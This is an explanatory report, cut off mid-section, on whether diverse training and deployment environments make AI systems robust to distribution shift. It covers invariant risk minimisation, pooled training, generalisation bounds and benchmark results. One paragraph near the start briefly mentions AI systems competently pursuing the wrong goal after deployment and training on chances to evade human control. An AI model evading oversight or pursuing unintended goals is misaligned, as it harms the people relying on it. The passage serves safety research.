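# Does deploying AI systems across diverse environments make them more robust? The evidence on distribution shift in real-world use

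## What does the claim say, and what is distribution shift?

Most of today's AI systems learn from examples. A developer gathers data, such as labelled photographs or recordings of a robot arm at work, and a training procedure adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) until the outputs fit the data. The developer then deploys the system, usually somewhere that differs from where the data came from. For example, a tumour detector trained on slides from one hospital may be used at another with different scanners and stains, or a driving model trained in Arizona may be used in snow. This mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift, and it often makes systems perform worse. One common proposal is to expose AI systems to many physical and social settings, which should reduce the drop in performance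 when they are used in a new one.

Put like that, the proposal runs together three practices that work quite differently.

### Three versions of the claim

A developer can use diverse environments in three ways. It can train a system on data from varied environments, as a robotics company might by recording its robots in two hundred kitchens instead of one laboratory before training starts. It can run one finished system in many environments, such as the same model in forty hospitals, on the theory that a system with a wide track record is more robust. It can also collect records of how the system performs in use, called deployment feedback, and use them to train or repair it.

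Running a finished system in many places changes nothing inside the system. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, which regulates medical software, has a word for such a model in its glossary of AI terms: it is "locked", meaning that it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input and does not change with use. After forty hospitals, a locked model is still, parameter for parameter, the model that entered the first one. The forty-first hospital gets exactly what it would have got if the other forty had never switched the thing on. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random won't repeat itself exactly, but its parameters stay put in just the same way.)

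So any benefit from wide use has to come another way. Engineers may see where the system fails, a hospital may write a rule about which patients the system shouldn't be used on, or a company that releases in stages may hold back the next stage. The developer may also learn from deployment by training a new version on the records. Even then, a failure at one hospital doesn't help patients at another until the new version is deployed. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, divides adaptation into "learning", when an algorithm determines how to change, for example from new cases added to its training database, and "updating", when the new version is deployed and users see the change.

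Learning from deployment and training on varied environments are more alike, since both affect the model through its training data. But a developer training on varied environments can choose them for their differences, while the data from deployment depends on where customers use the product and what they do with it.

Developers of robots and self-driving cars rely on all three versions of the claim, because they collect data in many homes and cities, operate fleets there, and retrain on what the fleets record. AI laboratories that build agents (systems that act over many steps, in a game or on a computer) keep widening the set of training environments, hoping the agents will then handle tasks outside it. In the same 2019 paper, the FDA counted the ability to learn from real-world use among the greatest benefits of AI-based medical software, although the products it had cleared by then were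 typically locked.

Distribution shift also concerns alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, starts from the worry that a system may follow human intentions in training and stop doing so in deployment. The worry is less that the system will lose competence in a new setting than that it could competently pursue the wrong goal. The survey describes two families of remedy, changing the training algorithm and expanding the training distribution. It covers only two ways of expanding the distribution in detail, which are adding inputs designed to make the system fail and adding other agents for it to interact with. Some alignment researchers would go much further and train on scenarios that ordinary training leaves out, such as a chance to evade human control, set in many different contexts.

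### Environments, shift and robustness

In this report, an environment is a setting that produces data in its own way, such as a hospital, a home, a city, a game level or a group of users. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) also counts times, measuring conditions and experimental interventions as environments. Much of the literature uses "domain" instead, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two words interchangeably.

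To make this exact, write $x$ for an input, such as a tissue slide, and $y$ for the right answer, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". An environment $e$ is then a joint distribution $P_e(x, y)$: it gives the probability, in that setting, of meeting the input $x$ together with the answer $y$. The joint distribution settles which inputs turn up, how common each answer is, and how inputs and answers go together. Distribution shift means that the training and test environments have different joint distributions:

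$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x, y)$$

When there are several training environments, Liu and colleagues say that shift occurs if the test distribution differs from the distribution of every one of them. Data from the training conditions are called in-distribution, and all other data are called out-of-distribution.

Any difference counts as a shift under this definition, and many differences do no harm. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with real-world shifts (new hospitals, new cameras, new countries) and includes only those where performance dropped substantially. It also lists datasets where the shift was real but performance did not drop substantially, including one on recognising objects in driving footage from different locations. A difference between two places is therefore not enough to show that a system needs protecting from it.

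The claim is that deploying AI systems in diverse environments makes them more robust. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, uses an international standard's definition of robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a ...". Some definitions, including the FDA glossary's, also cover deliberate attacks. The evidence on environment diversity mostly concerns ordinary change, so this report uses "robustness" in that sense unless it mentions attacks.

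Under this definition, a system can be robust and still perform badly, because it only has to maintain its performance. A tumour detector that decides by coin flip is right about half the time in every hospital, so it would count as perfectly robust. Assessing robustness therefore requires both the level of performance in the new environment and the drop from the old one. Koh and colleagues advise developers of new methods to report results both in and out of distribution.

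No system can be robust to every possible shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Suppose that tomorrow the pictures look just as they do today, but everything people used to call a cat is now a dog, and vice versa. No classifier could adapt, because the pictures contain no sign of the change. Any claim that variety makes a system robust must therefore assume something, explicitly or not, about how new environments resemble the old ones.

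### Three kinds of shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer given the input, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability of an input given the answer. In the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the factor it is multiplied by stays the same.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not change.

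In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that belong to each answer look the same. For example, flu causes the same cough and fever in January and July, but it is much more common in January, so a cough is better evidence of flu then.

Concept shift occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. A system translating a foreign word for a fizzy drink into everyday American English should write "soda" in some regions and "pop" in others. Training on more regions cannot alone fix this, because no single word is right everywhere. The input must also show where the reader lives.

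Real shifts are rarely just covariate shift or just label shift. A new hospital may have both different scanners and sicker patients. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming only one of the two is too narrow for common tasks, and it analyses a type of shift that combines them.

Much of the case for variety rests on one way the relation can change, which is when a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training environments, breaks elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. What counts as a cow has not changed, but the link between cows and grass, the feature the network picked up, no longer holds.

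### One test in two clinics

Label shift looks like the mildest of the three, but its effects surprise people. For example, suppose a diagnostic test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it is positive for 90% of patients who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning it is negative for 90% of those who don't. The test is first used in a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, and then in a general practice, where only 2% do.

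| Out of 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic (20% ill) | General practice (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of the ill) | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 of 260, about 69% | 18 of 116, about 16% |
| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

In the clinic an alarm is more likely right than wrong. In the general practice about five alarms in six are false, though the test is the same and treats each kind of patient just as it did before. All that changed is the supply of healthy people, who generate false alarms. In general, if a share $\pi$ of patients is ill, the probability that an alarm is right is

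$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi)}$$

The bottom row of the table shows that overall accuracy is 90% in both places. A manufacturer could therefore correctly report that performance was unchanged in the new environment, even though a doctor there could correctly complain that most of the alarms are false. Whether the test was robust depends on which measure of performance needs to stay the same.

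### What exactly gets tested

Studies of robustness also differ in how much data from the new setting they allow. In domain generalisation, a system trains on several environments and must then perform well in a new one without any data from it. Researchers simulate this with a held-out environment, which they use only for testing. In adaptation, the system or its developers first get some data from the new setting, and even a little can help a lot.

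At the general practice, the test raises an alarm for a share $0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\pi$ of patients. If staff count 116 alarms in 1,000 patients, they can solve for $\pi$ and get 2% without confirming a single diagnosis, which tells them that most alarms there are false. Dive into Deep Learning generalizes this calculation to any number of possible answers, but it works only if the shift is a pure label shift. For covariate shift, the same chapter describes giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. This fails when the new setting produces inputs that could never have occurred in training, because there are no such examples to reweight. A system that performs well after such corrections has shown that it can adapt, which is a weaker achievement than performing well in the new setting from the start.

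Then there is the choice between the average and the worst case. The default way to use data from many environments is pooled training: put everything together and minimise the average error (the technical name is empirical risk minimisation). An average can hide a great deal. A model that Koh and colleagues tested on recognising land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa. On a test set with nine American images for every African one, it would score about 53%, and the African figure would all but vanish. Worst-group performance is the score in the environment or subgroup where the system does worst, here 32.8%. Arjovsky and colleagues set the strictest standard of this kind. Their target is the largest error over all environments that could arise, seen or unseen:

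$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e} R^{e}(f)$$

where $R^{e}(f)$ is the average error of the predictor $f$ in environment $e$. They mean "all" generously, and mention environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. Nobody can measure that maximum, so in practice researchers report the worst of the environments they happen to have.

A dataset can cover more environments while containing less data. The tumour dataset in WILDS has 455,954 examples from 5 hospitals, or about 91,000 per hospital. The wildlife dataset has fewer than half as many examples, 203,029, but they come from 323 cameras, or about 630 per camera, which gives it more than sixty times as many environments. Environment diversity also depends on how much the environments differ, so three hundred cameras in one forest might provide less of it than ten on different continents. A team that adds hospitals to its training set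 usually adds slides too. If accuracy then rises, the team can tell whether the new hospitals helped only by comparing training sets that have the same total number of slides but different numbers of hospitals.

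## Why would training on varied environments help, and when would it not?

Extra training environments can help a system cope with a new one in three ways. First, they can widen coverage, so that the new environment falls among those the system trained on. Second, they can break a spurious correlation, so that relying on the misleading feature no longer helps. Third, if the training procedure keeps the environments separate, it can compare them, look for a relation between inputs and answers that holds in all of them, and rely only on that relation. Pooled training can provide the first two benefits, but it discards the record of which environment each example came from, so comparing environments requires a different algorithm.

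### Coverage

A driving model trained only in sunshine has to extrapolate when it rains. If the developer adds rainy drives to the training set, rain is no longer a distribution shift. That doesn't help with snow, though, so a developer who relies on covering conditions in training has to guess which ones the system will meet. The further the system generalises beyond its training data, the less accurate that guess has to be.

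*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied training tasks must be for a model to do well on tasks outside the training range, using a very simple setting. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to infer a hidden linear function from up to fifty examples. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. They trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed pole, from 15° (a small cap) to 180° (the whole sphere), and then tested it on tasks from the whole sphere. When the angle was below about 120°, models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the part of the sphere left out of training. Adding noise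 to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°.

So the training tasks had to cover a wide range, but not every possibility. In a further 480 models, Goddard and colleagues varied both the number of training tasks and their spread, and success outside the cap depended on both. Wide training was less useful when the models had only a few examples of a task from inside the cap. In that case, the narrowly trained models beat ordinary least squares, the standard general-purpose method, while the widely trained ones only about matched it.

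Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for a simplified, one-layer transformer in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. The model can solve any task that combines directions found in its training tasks, even in regions where no training task fell, but it can't solve tasks that point outside those directions. For instance, training on north-south and east-west tasks would cover north-east, but not up. This result can't fully explain the sphere experiment, because even a 15° cap contains enough directions to build every other one, yet the models trained on it still did badly elsewhere.

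*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) argues that uniform coverage, which gives every part of the range equal weight, is best for a developer who knows the range of possible inputs but not which of them will turn up. If a system gets 5% of uniformly spread inputs wrong, it is wrong at most half the time in a region that makes up a tenth of the range, even if all its errors fall there. If the training distribution gave that region only 1% of the weight, the system could get everything there wrong and still average 5% error.

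The proof assumes that the developer can reach the same average error with any training distribution, and that the worst case ranges over all test distributions that are spread widely enough. Loukas and colleagues point out that it does not account for the learner's built-in preferences for some rules over others, or for the error from having finite data. The proof also matters less when the developer knows something about the test conditions. For example, a company that expects 95% of its customers to live in cities has little reason to record half its data on farms.

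### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to build a small example of a spurious correlation in which we can work out exactly what an added environment does. They labelled digits 0 to 4 "low" and 5 to 9 "high", then flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The two training environments are the same size (30,000 images each, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020)).

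In the pooled data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. When they disagree, colour is correct more often, so the rule with the fewest errors follows colour and ignores shape. That rule scores 10% in the test environment. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the pooled data scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. The training score shows that it had also memorised some individual images, because no rule based only on colour and shape can exceed 85%.

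Training for the worst environment instead of the average wouldn't help, because colour is right 80% of the time even in the worse of the two environments, while shape is right only 75% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, this kind of training amounts to reweighting the environments in the average, and any weighted average of 90% and 80% is at least 80%.

A third environment of equal size, in which colour is right $q$ per cent of the time, makes shape the better guide only if

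$$\frac{90 + 80 + q}{3} < 75, \quad \text{that is, if } q < 55.$$

| Colour right in each training environment | Colour right on average | Better guide | Test score of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | colour | 10% |
| 90%, 80%, 85% | 85% | colour | 10% |
| 90%, 80%, 60% | 77% | colour | 10% |
| 90%, 80%, 50% | 73% | shape | 75% |

Adding environments in which colour is right 85% of the time doesn't help, however many are added, and it makes the problem harder to fix. With two environments, adding a third in which colour is right 50% of the time is enough to make shape the better guide. But if a developer has already pooled eight environments in which colour is right 85% of the time on average, even a ninth in which colour is always wrong only lowers the average to about 76%, still above shape. The benefit of pooled training depends on how unreliable the misleading feature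 is across the whole mixture, so adding more of the same environments dilutes the effect of one that would have helped.

The table describes a yes-or-no decision. If the model also gave a confidence level, colour would still affect that confidence where shape decides the answer. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) analyses a linear model in which some of the training data come from experiments that break the misleading link. In that model, training on the pooled data leaves some weight on the misleading feature unless all of the data come from such experiments.

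The example also depends on the flipped labels. Without them, a rule based on shape would always be right, and one based on colour would make more errors. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that pooled training is sensible when some rule is always right, although it may need data from many environments. They suggest that photographs labelled by people looking at them are often close to this case. Predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray is different, because the X-ray may not contain enough information to determine the result.

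Adding environments can even create a misleading feature. If one hospital supplies most of the ill patients and another supplies most of the healthy ones, a network can do well by recognising the hospital instead of the illness. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies this problem under the name "provenance shift".

### Comparing environments

Shape is right 75% of the time in both training environments, while colour is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Pooling hides that difference. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, to use it. IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. It then solves

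$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^{e}(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to } w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^{e}(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

In words, it minimizes total error over representations for which the same classifier is best in every environment. If $\Phi$ keeps only colour, the best classifier for a red image is 90% confident in one environment and 80% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If $\Phi$ keeps only shape, the best classifier is 75% confident in both. The constraint therefore rules out colour, even though colour gives fewer errors.

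This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It minimises the pooled error plus a penalty for each environment,

$$\lambda \,\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^{e}(w \cdot \Phi) \rVert^{2},$$

which is large when scaling all the outputs up or down would improve the fit in that environment. On the coloured digits, the resulting network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, so compared with pooled training it lost about 17 points in training and gained about 50 in the test. A network that saw only grey images scored 73% in both.

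Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the conditions the model meets after training. An ideal rule based on shape scores 75% everywhere, while one based on colour scores 85% under training conditions and 10% in the reversed environment. The shape rule is more accurate on average only if the reversed environment occurs more than about 13% of the time. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) found the same trade-off between stability and average performance more generally, and concluded that how much stability is desirable depends on how worried one is about large shifts.

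How many environments does the method need? Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answered this for a simple model of the world. Some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and $d_e$ further features relate to it differently in each environment. All the features are Gaussian, the input is a linear mixture of them, and the developer has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. If

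$$E > d_e,$$

the best solution under IRM uses only the stable features. Otherwise it relies on misleading ones, because some combination of them looks stable across the training environments and lowers the error. With 50 misleading features, then, 51 environments are enough and 50 are not. They also have to differ in the right way, because each environment rules out one combination and a copy of an existing one rules out nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about splitting a dataset at random, which yields two sets of examples but only one environment.

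The coloured digits have only one misleading feature, which may be why two environments were enough. Photographs are harder because the background, lighting, camera and framing can all be misleading. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more misleading features than any developer has environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a less encouraging result for non-linear mixtures, the relevant case for images. They construct a predictor that ignores the misleading features on almost all the training data, and so incurs almost no penalty, but behaves just like a pooled model in any environment far enough from the training ones. If the misleading correlation reverses there, the predictor gets nearly everything wrong. The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might never find it. Still, a low penalty in training doesn't guarantee good performance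 in distant environments. It does if the training environments roughly cover the space of possible ones, but they note that pooled training could then be expected to do just as well.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the approximation, IRMv1, can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems modelled on the original examples, and can do worse in new environments than pooled training. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) extended the coloured digits in several ways and found that IRMv1 works better when the reliability of colour varies more between training environments.

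Large differences between training environments may help pooled training too. Zheng and Teng (2026) note in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that pooled training sometimes outperforms methods designed for new environments. They derived bounds under which the predictions of pooled training approach those of a stable predictor as the training environments move further apart, and they proved that the two can perform comparably under certain conditions on the data. Larger differences alone may not be enough. If colour were right 100% and 70% of the time instead of 90% and 80%, the training environments would differ three times as much, but the average would still be 85% and the pooled rule would still follow colour.

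### What the bounds guarantee

Learning theorists have also tried to bound the error in a new environment without a particular story about misleading features. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a well-known bound in 2010, which Loukas and colleagues restate as

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + d_{H}(\text{train}, \text{new}) + \lambda.$$

Here $d_H$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, counting only differences that the available predictors can detect, and $\lambda$ is small when a single rule could do well in both environments. The bound assumes very little about how the environments relate, because $d_H$ and $\lambda$ account for their differences. The number of training environments doesn't appear in it. Adding one helps if it moves the training mixture closer to the new environment, and can hurt if it moves the mixture further away. When the right answer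 changes between environments, as with "soda" and "pop", $\lambda$ stays large no matter how much data the developer collects.

A developer without labelled data from the new environment can't calculate $\lambda$, so the bound is more useful for reasoning about generalization than for predicting it. Loukas and colleagues cite an empirical test by Ramakrishna Vedantam and colleagues, who concluded that the theory "cannot be used to great effect for predicting generalization in practice".

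*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives a newer bound for pooled training, with one term for the distance between the distributions, one for the difference between the lowest errors achievable in each, and one for sampling error. Only the sampling error depends on the amount of data, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many slides from the same hospitals would halve it without changing the other two terms.

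Any theoretical result about the number of environments requires an assumption about where environments come from. In 2011, Gilles Blanchard and colleagues introduced the standard assumption that environments are random draws from a larger distribution. If the environments are hospitals, for example, each hospital is like one respondent in a poll, and the number of hospitals is the sample size. Blanchard and colleagues also assumed that the environments resemble one another, and their guarantee covers only average performance across new environments.

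Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, dropped the requirement of resemblance and asked for good performance in almost every new environment. They assume that the training and new environments are independent draws from the same source, that the developer has enough data from each to measure errors there accurately, and that some available rule does reasonably well in all of them. If a developer chooses the rule whose worst training environment is least bad, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the share of new environments in which its error exceeds a chosen threshold is at most of the order of

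$$\frac{d \log^{2} n + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training environments. The quantity $d$ describes how varied the environments are from the point of view of the available rules. It is the size of the largest group of environments that the rules can divide in every possible way, so that for each division some rule does well on one side and badly on the other. If the environments are similar enough, $d$ is 1 and a few of them suffice. The share of bad environments falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, and Dwork and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general.

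Training on pooled data from varied environments doesn't guarantee that a model will work well in each of them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two rules, one with 30% error in every environment and the other with no error in half of them and 50% in the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25%, so pooled training selects it, even though it does no better than chance in half of the environments.

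If the budget is fixed, more environments mean fewer examples from each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, worked out how far a developer can take this. For a yes-or-no classification problem with a bounded loss, a limited class of rules and not too many borderline cases, the number of examples $N$ needed per environment to reach a given training error satisfies

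$$N \ge \frac{a}{E} + b,$$

where $E$ is the number of environments and $a$ and $b$ depend on the target error and the difficulty of the problem. More environments reduce the requirement for each, but never below $b$. To see what this means for a budget, take $a = 10{,}000$ and $b = 100$, which are invented values. Ten environments would need at least 1,100 examples each, or 11,000 in all. A hundred would need 200 each, or 20,000, and a thousand would need 110 each, or 110,000. (The real requirement is somewhat higher, since Zheng drops a positive term to get the simple formula.) So a developer can't keep adding environments by thinning out the data forever.

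Zheng's bound on the error in new environments also has a term for the distance between the training environments and the new ones. Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term" without access to the new environments.

### Will new environments resemble the old ones?

All these results require the future to resemble the past in some respect. Dwork and colleagues' result requires new environments to come from the same source as the old ones. Loukas and colleagues' requires a known range that contains the new inputs, and IRM requires the relation that was stable across the training environments to remain stable in new ones. In the coloured-digits example, colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the training environments but only 10% of the time in the new one. The new environment is hardly a draw from the same source, so the guarantee for random draws does not cover it.

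Developers rarely draw environments at random. A robotics company that records in the kitchens of volunteers has a sample of volunteers' kitchens, and its next customers may live differently. IRM has a weaker requirement than random sampling, because the relation only has to persist in the new environment, however unusual that environment is. This is often a reasonable assumption, since gravity, for example, is the same in every kitchen.

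But IRM has to infer which relations are stable from the training environments, and a relation that happens not to vary there looks stable. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both training environments, it would have looked as stable as shape and produced fewer errors. No algorithm could have identified the unstable relation from those data alone, because that required knowing that the researchers had added the colour afterwards. Time makes this worse because all training environments lie in the past, and even a thousand hospitals observed in the same year share the conditions of that year.

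### Models that look equal in training

In the coloured digits example, the training data favour the wrong feature, but training data often favour neither the right feature nor the wrong one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Which one the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting parameters.

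Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that people stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so we can estimate only that difference from the early data. A disease with $\beta = 1.1$ and $D = 1$ and another with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$ both grow at 0.1 a day at first, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But in the model, about 0.4% of the population are infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second.

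Data from twenty more towns in the first weeks of the same outbreak wouldn't help to choose between these models, since both fit early growth anywhere, but data from one town past its peak would help. As with the colours, an extra environment is useful if the candidate rules make different predictions for it.

The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data on a mostly British group of patients. Genetic variants often occur together, so a predictor can use any one of a cluster with little effect on its accuracy, and the 1,000 predictors differed only in which variants they used. They performed about equally well on other British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients the study classed as "non-British". A predictor's rank in the British group correlated only weakly with its rank in the non-British group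 (0.135). D'Amour and colleagues also retrained neural networks for images, language, medical scans and health records, changing only details such as the random seed, and found underspecification in every application.

In the coloured digits example, a model that ignores the misleading feature loses accuracy under training conditions. With underspecification, a robust predictor may already be among those that perform equally well, so choosing it need not reduce accuracy under those conditions. But developers can't identify it using ordinary held-out data from the training environments, so D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check for the specific behaviour the application requires.

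## Does more varied training data make image classifiers more robust?

Researchers have tested the effect of varied training data on robustness most thoroughly in image classifiers, because they can train thousands of them and score each one automatically. Adding images of the kind a classifier will later have to classify greatly improves its accuracy on that kind. The evidence that variety also prepares a classifier for kinds of image still missing from the training set is much weaker.

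### The gap after training on many environments

For WILDS, a 2020 collection of ten datasets with real-world distribution shifts, Koh and colleagues trained standard models on pooled data and compared their scores in known conditions with their scores in new environments. The table shows five of the datasets. Each row has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Environments in the dataset | Score in known conditions | Score in new environments |
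|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | 5 hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | 323 cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Identifying altered genes from cell images | 51 laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Finding wheat heads in field photographs | 47 places and times | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Completing computer code | 8,421 code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A model may score lower in a new place only because the place is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for instance, and densely packed heads are difficult to tell apart. Koh and colleagues checked for this by training a second model on a mixture that included some of the new fields. It scored 63.3 on the new fields, compared with 49.6 for the model trained without them, so most of the drop came from unfamiliarity rather than from the fields being harder.

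Training on many environments doesn't remove the gap. The code model was trained on more than 5,300 repositories and still lost 7.5 points on new ones. Koh and colleagues didn't vary the number of environments, so the table doesn't show how much larger the gap would have been with fewer.

The gap can nearly close when the task is narrow. AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025) describes a model for spotting bighorn sheep that was about as accurate at new sites as at its training sites, as long as the backgrounds in its training images varied enough. It reached almost 90% accuracy with 10,000 training images, a small fraction of what similar models needed. However, the new sites were in the same region as the training sites, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work in other parts of the world.

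### Special methods against pooled training

On WILDS, methods that compare environments, such as invariant risk minimisation, rarely did better than pooled training, although they should get more out of the same variety. In the wildlife photographs, pooled training scored 31.0 at new cameras and invariant risk minimisation scored 15.1. CORAL, a method that pushes a network's internal features towards the same averages and spreads in every environment, scored slightly higher than pooling, at 32.8. On the tumour slides, all three alternatives that Koh and colleagues tried scored lower than pooled training on average, although the results varied a lot between training runs.

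These methods had one clear success, on a dataset of online comments where the task is to identify toxic ones. The score is worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the demographic group where the model does worst. Pooled training reached 56%, while group DRO, which trains for the worst group instead of the average, reached 70%. However, all the groups were in the training data, so the method only had to balance known groups, not handle a new one.

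Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) asked why so many published methods had nevertheless reported gains. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they built DomainBed, a testing system that gave pooled training and eight special methods the same networks, data and amount of tuning. It covered seven image datasets, including one of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same types of object. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

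No special method beat pooled training by more than one percentage point on average. When settings were chosen using data from the training environments, pooled training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best alternative, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. Pooled training also beat the best previously published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to their larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or recoloured ones), and noted that the same changes might also help some of the competing methods.

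The coloured digits show how much tuning matters. Every method has settings that someone must choose, and a fair test requires choosing them without looking at the test environment. With settings chosen this way, invariant risk minimisation averaged 51.8% on the digits and pooled training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using data from the test environment, invariant risk minimisation rose to 70.2% and pooled training only to 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could therefore find the stable rule, but a developer without data from the new environment could not have known which version of the model had found it.

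These results are six years old, and the field has mostly accepted them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent testing, and WILDS with showing that even methods that excel on artificial shifts still have large gaps on natural ones.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, were more hopeful because they tested a wider range of remedies. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. In each dataset they created three kinds of shift: a misleading link between the label and some other attribute, values of that attribute that were rare in training, and values that were missing from training altogether. Data augmentation and pretraining (training a model on a large general dataset before training it on the task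 itself) often gave large gains. Methods designed for new environments offered limited improvement and were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

But no method was best everywhere. Randomly changing the colours of images was essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on tissue slides. Wiles and colleagues attributed this to whether an alteration imitates a way the images really vary. If it doesn't, the model may waste capacity learning to ignore it. The results also depended on what the model had to identify. On a dataset of coloured shapes, every method worked perfectly when the model had to name the colour of an unfamiliar shape, but not when it had to name a shape in an unfamiliar colour. Wiles and colleagues concluded that a developer can't pick the best method from the dataset alone, and recommended focusing on cases where something is known about the coming shift.

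### CLIP and the drawings

Pretraining makes it harder to tell whether a test environment is new to a network. Most of the networks in DomainBed were pretrained on other images before being trained on any of its environments. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) lists this among the defects of the DomainBed rules, because test environments are supposed to be unseen and the rules don't address which images were used in pretraining.

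CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions by training on 400 million pairs. Earlier classifiers had mostly trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, nearly all photographs. They struggled with sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP did well on both photographs and drawings, and many researchers took this as a sign that it could generalise to new kinds of image.

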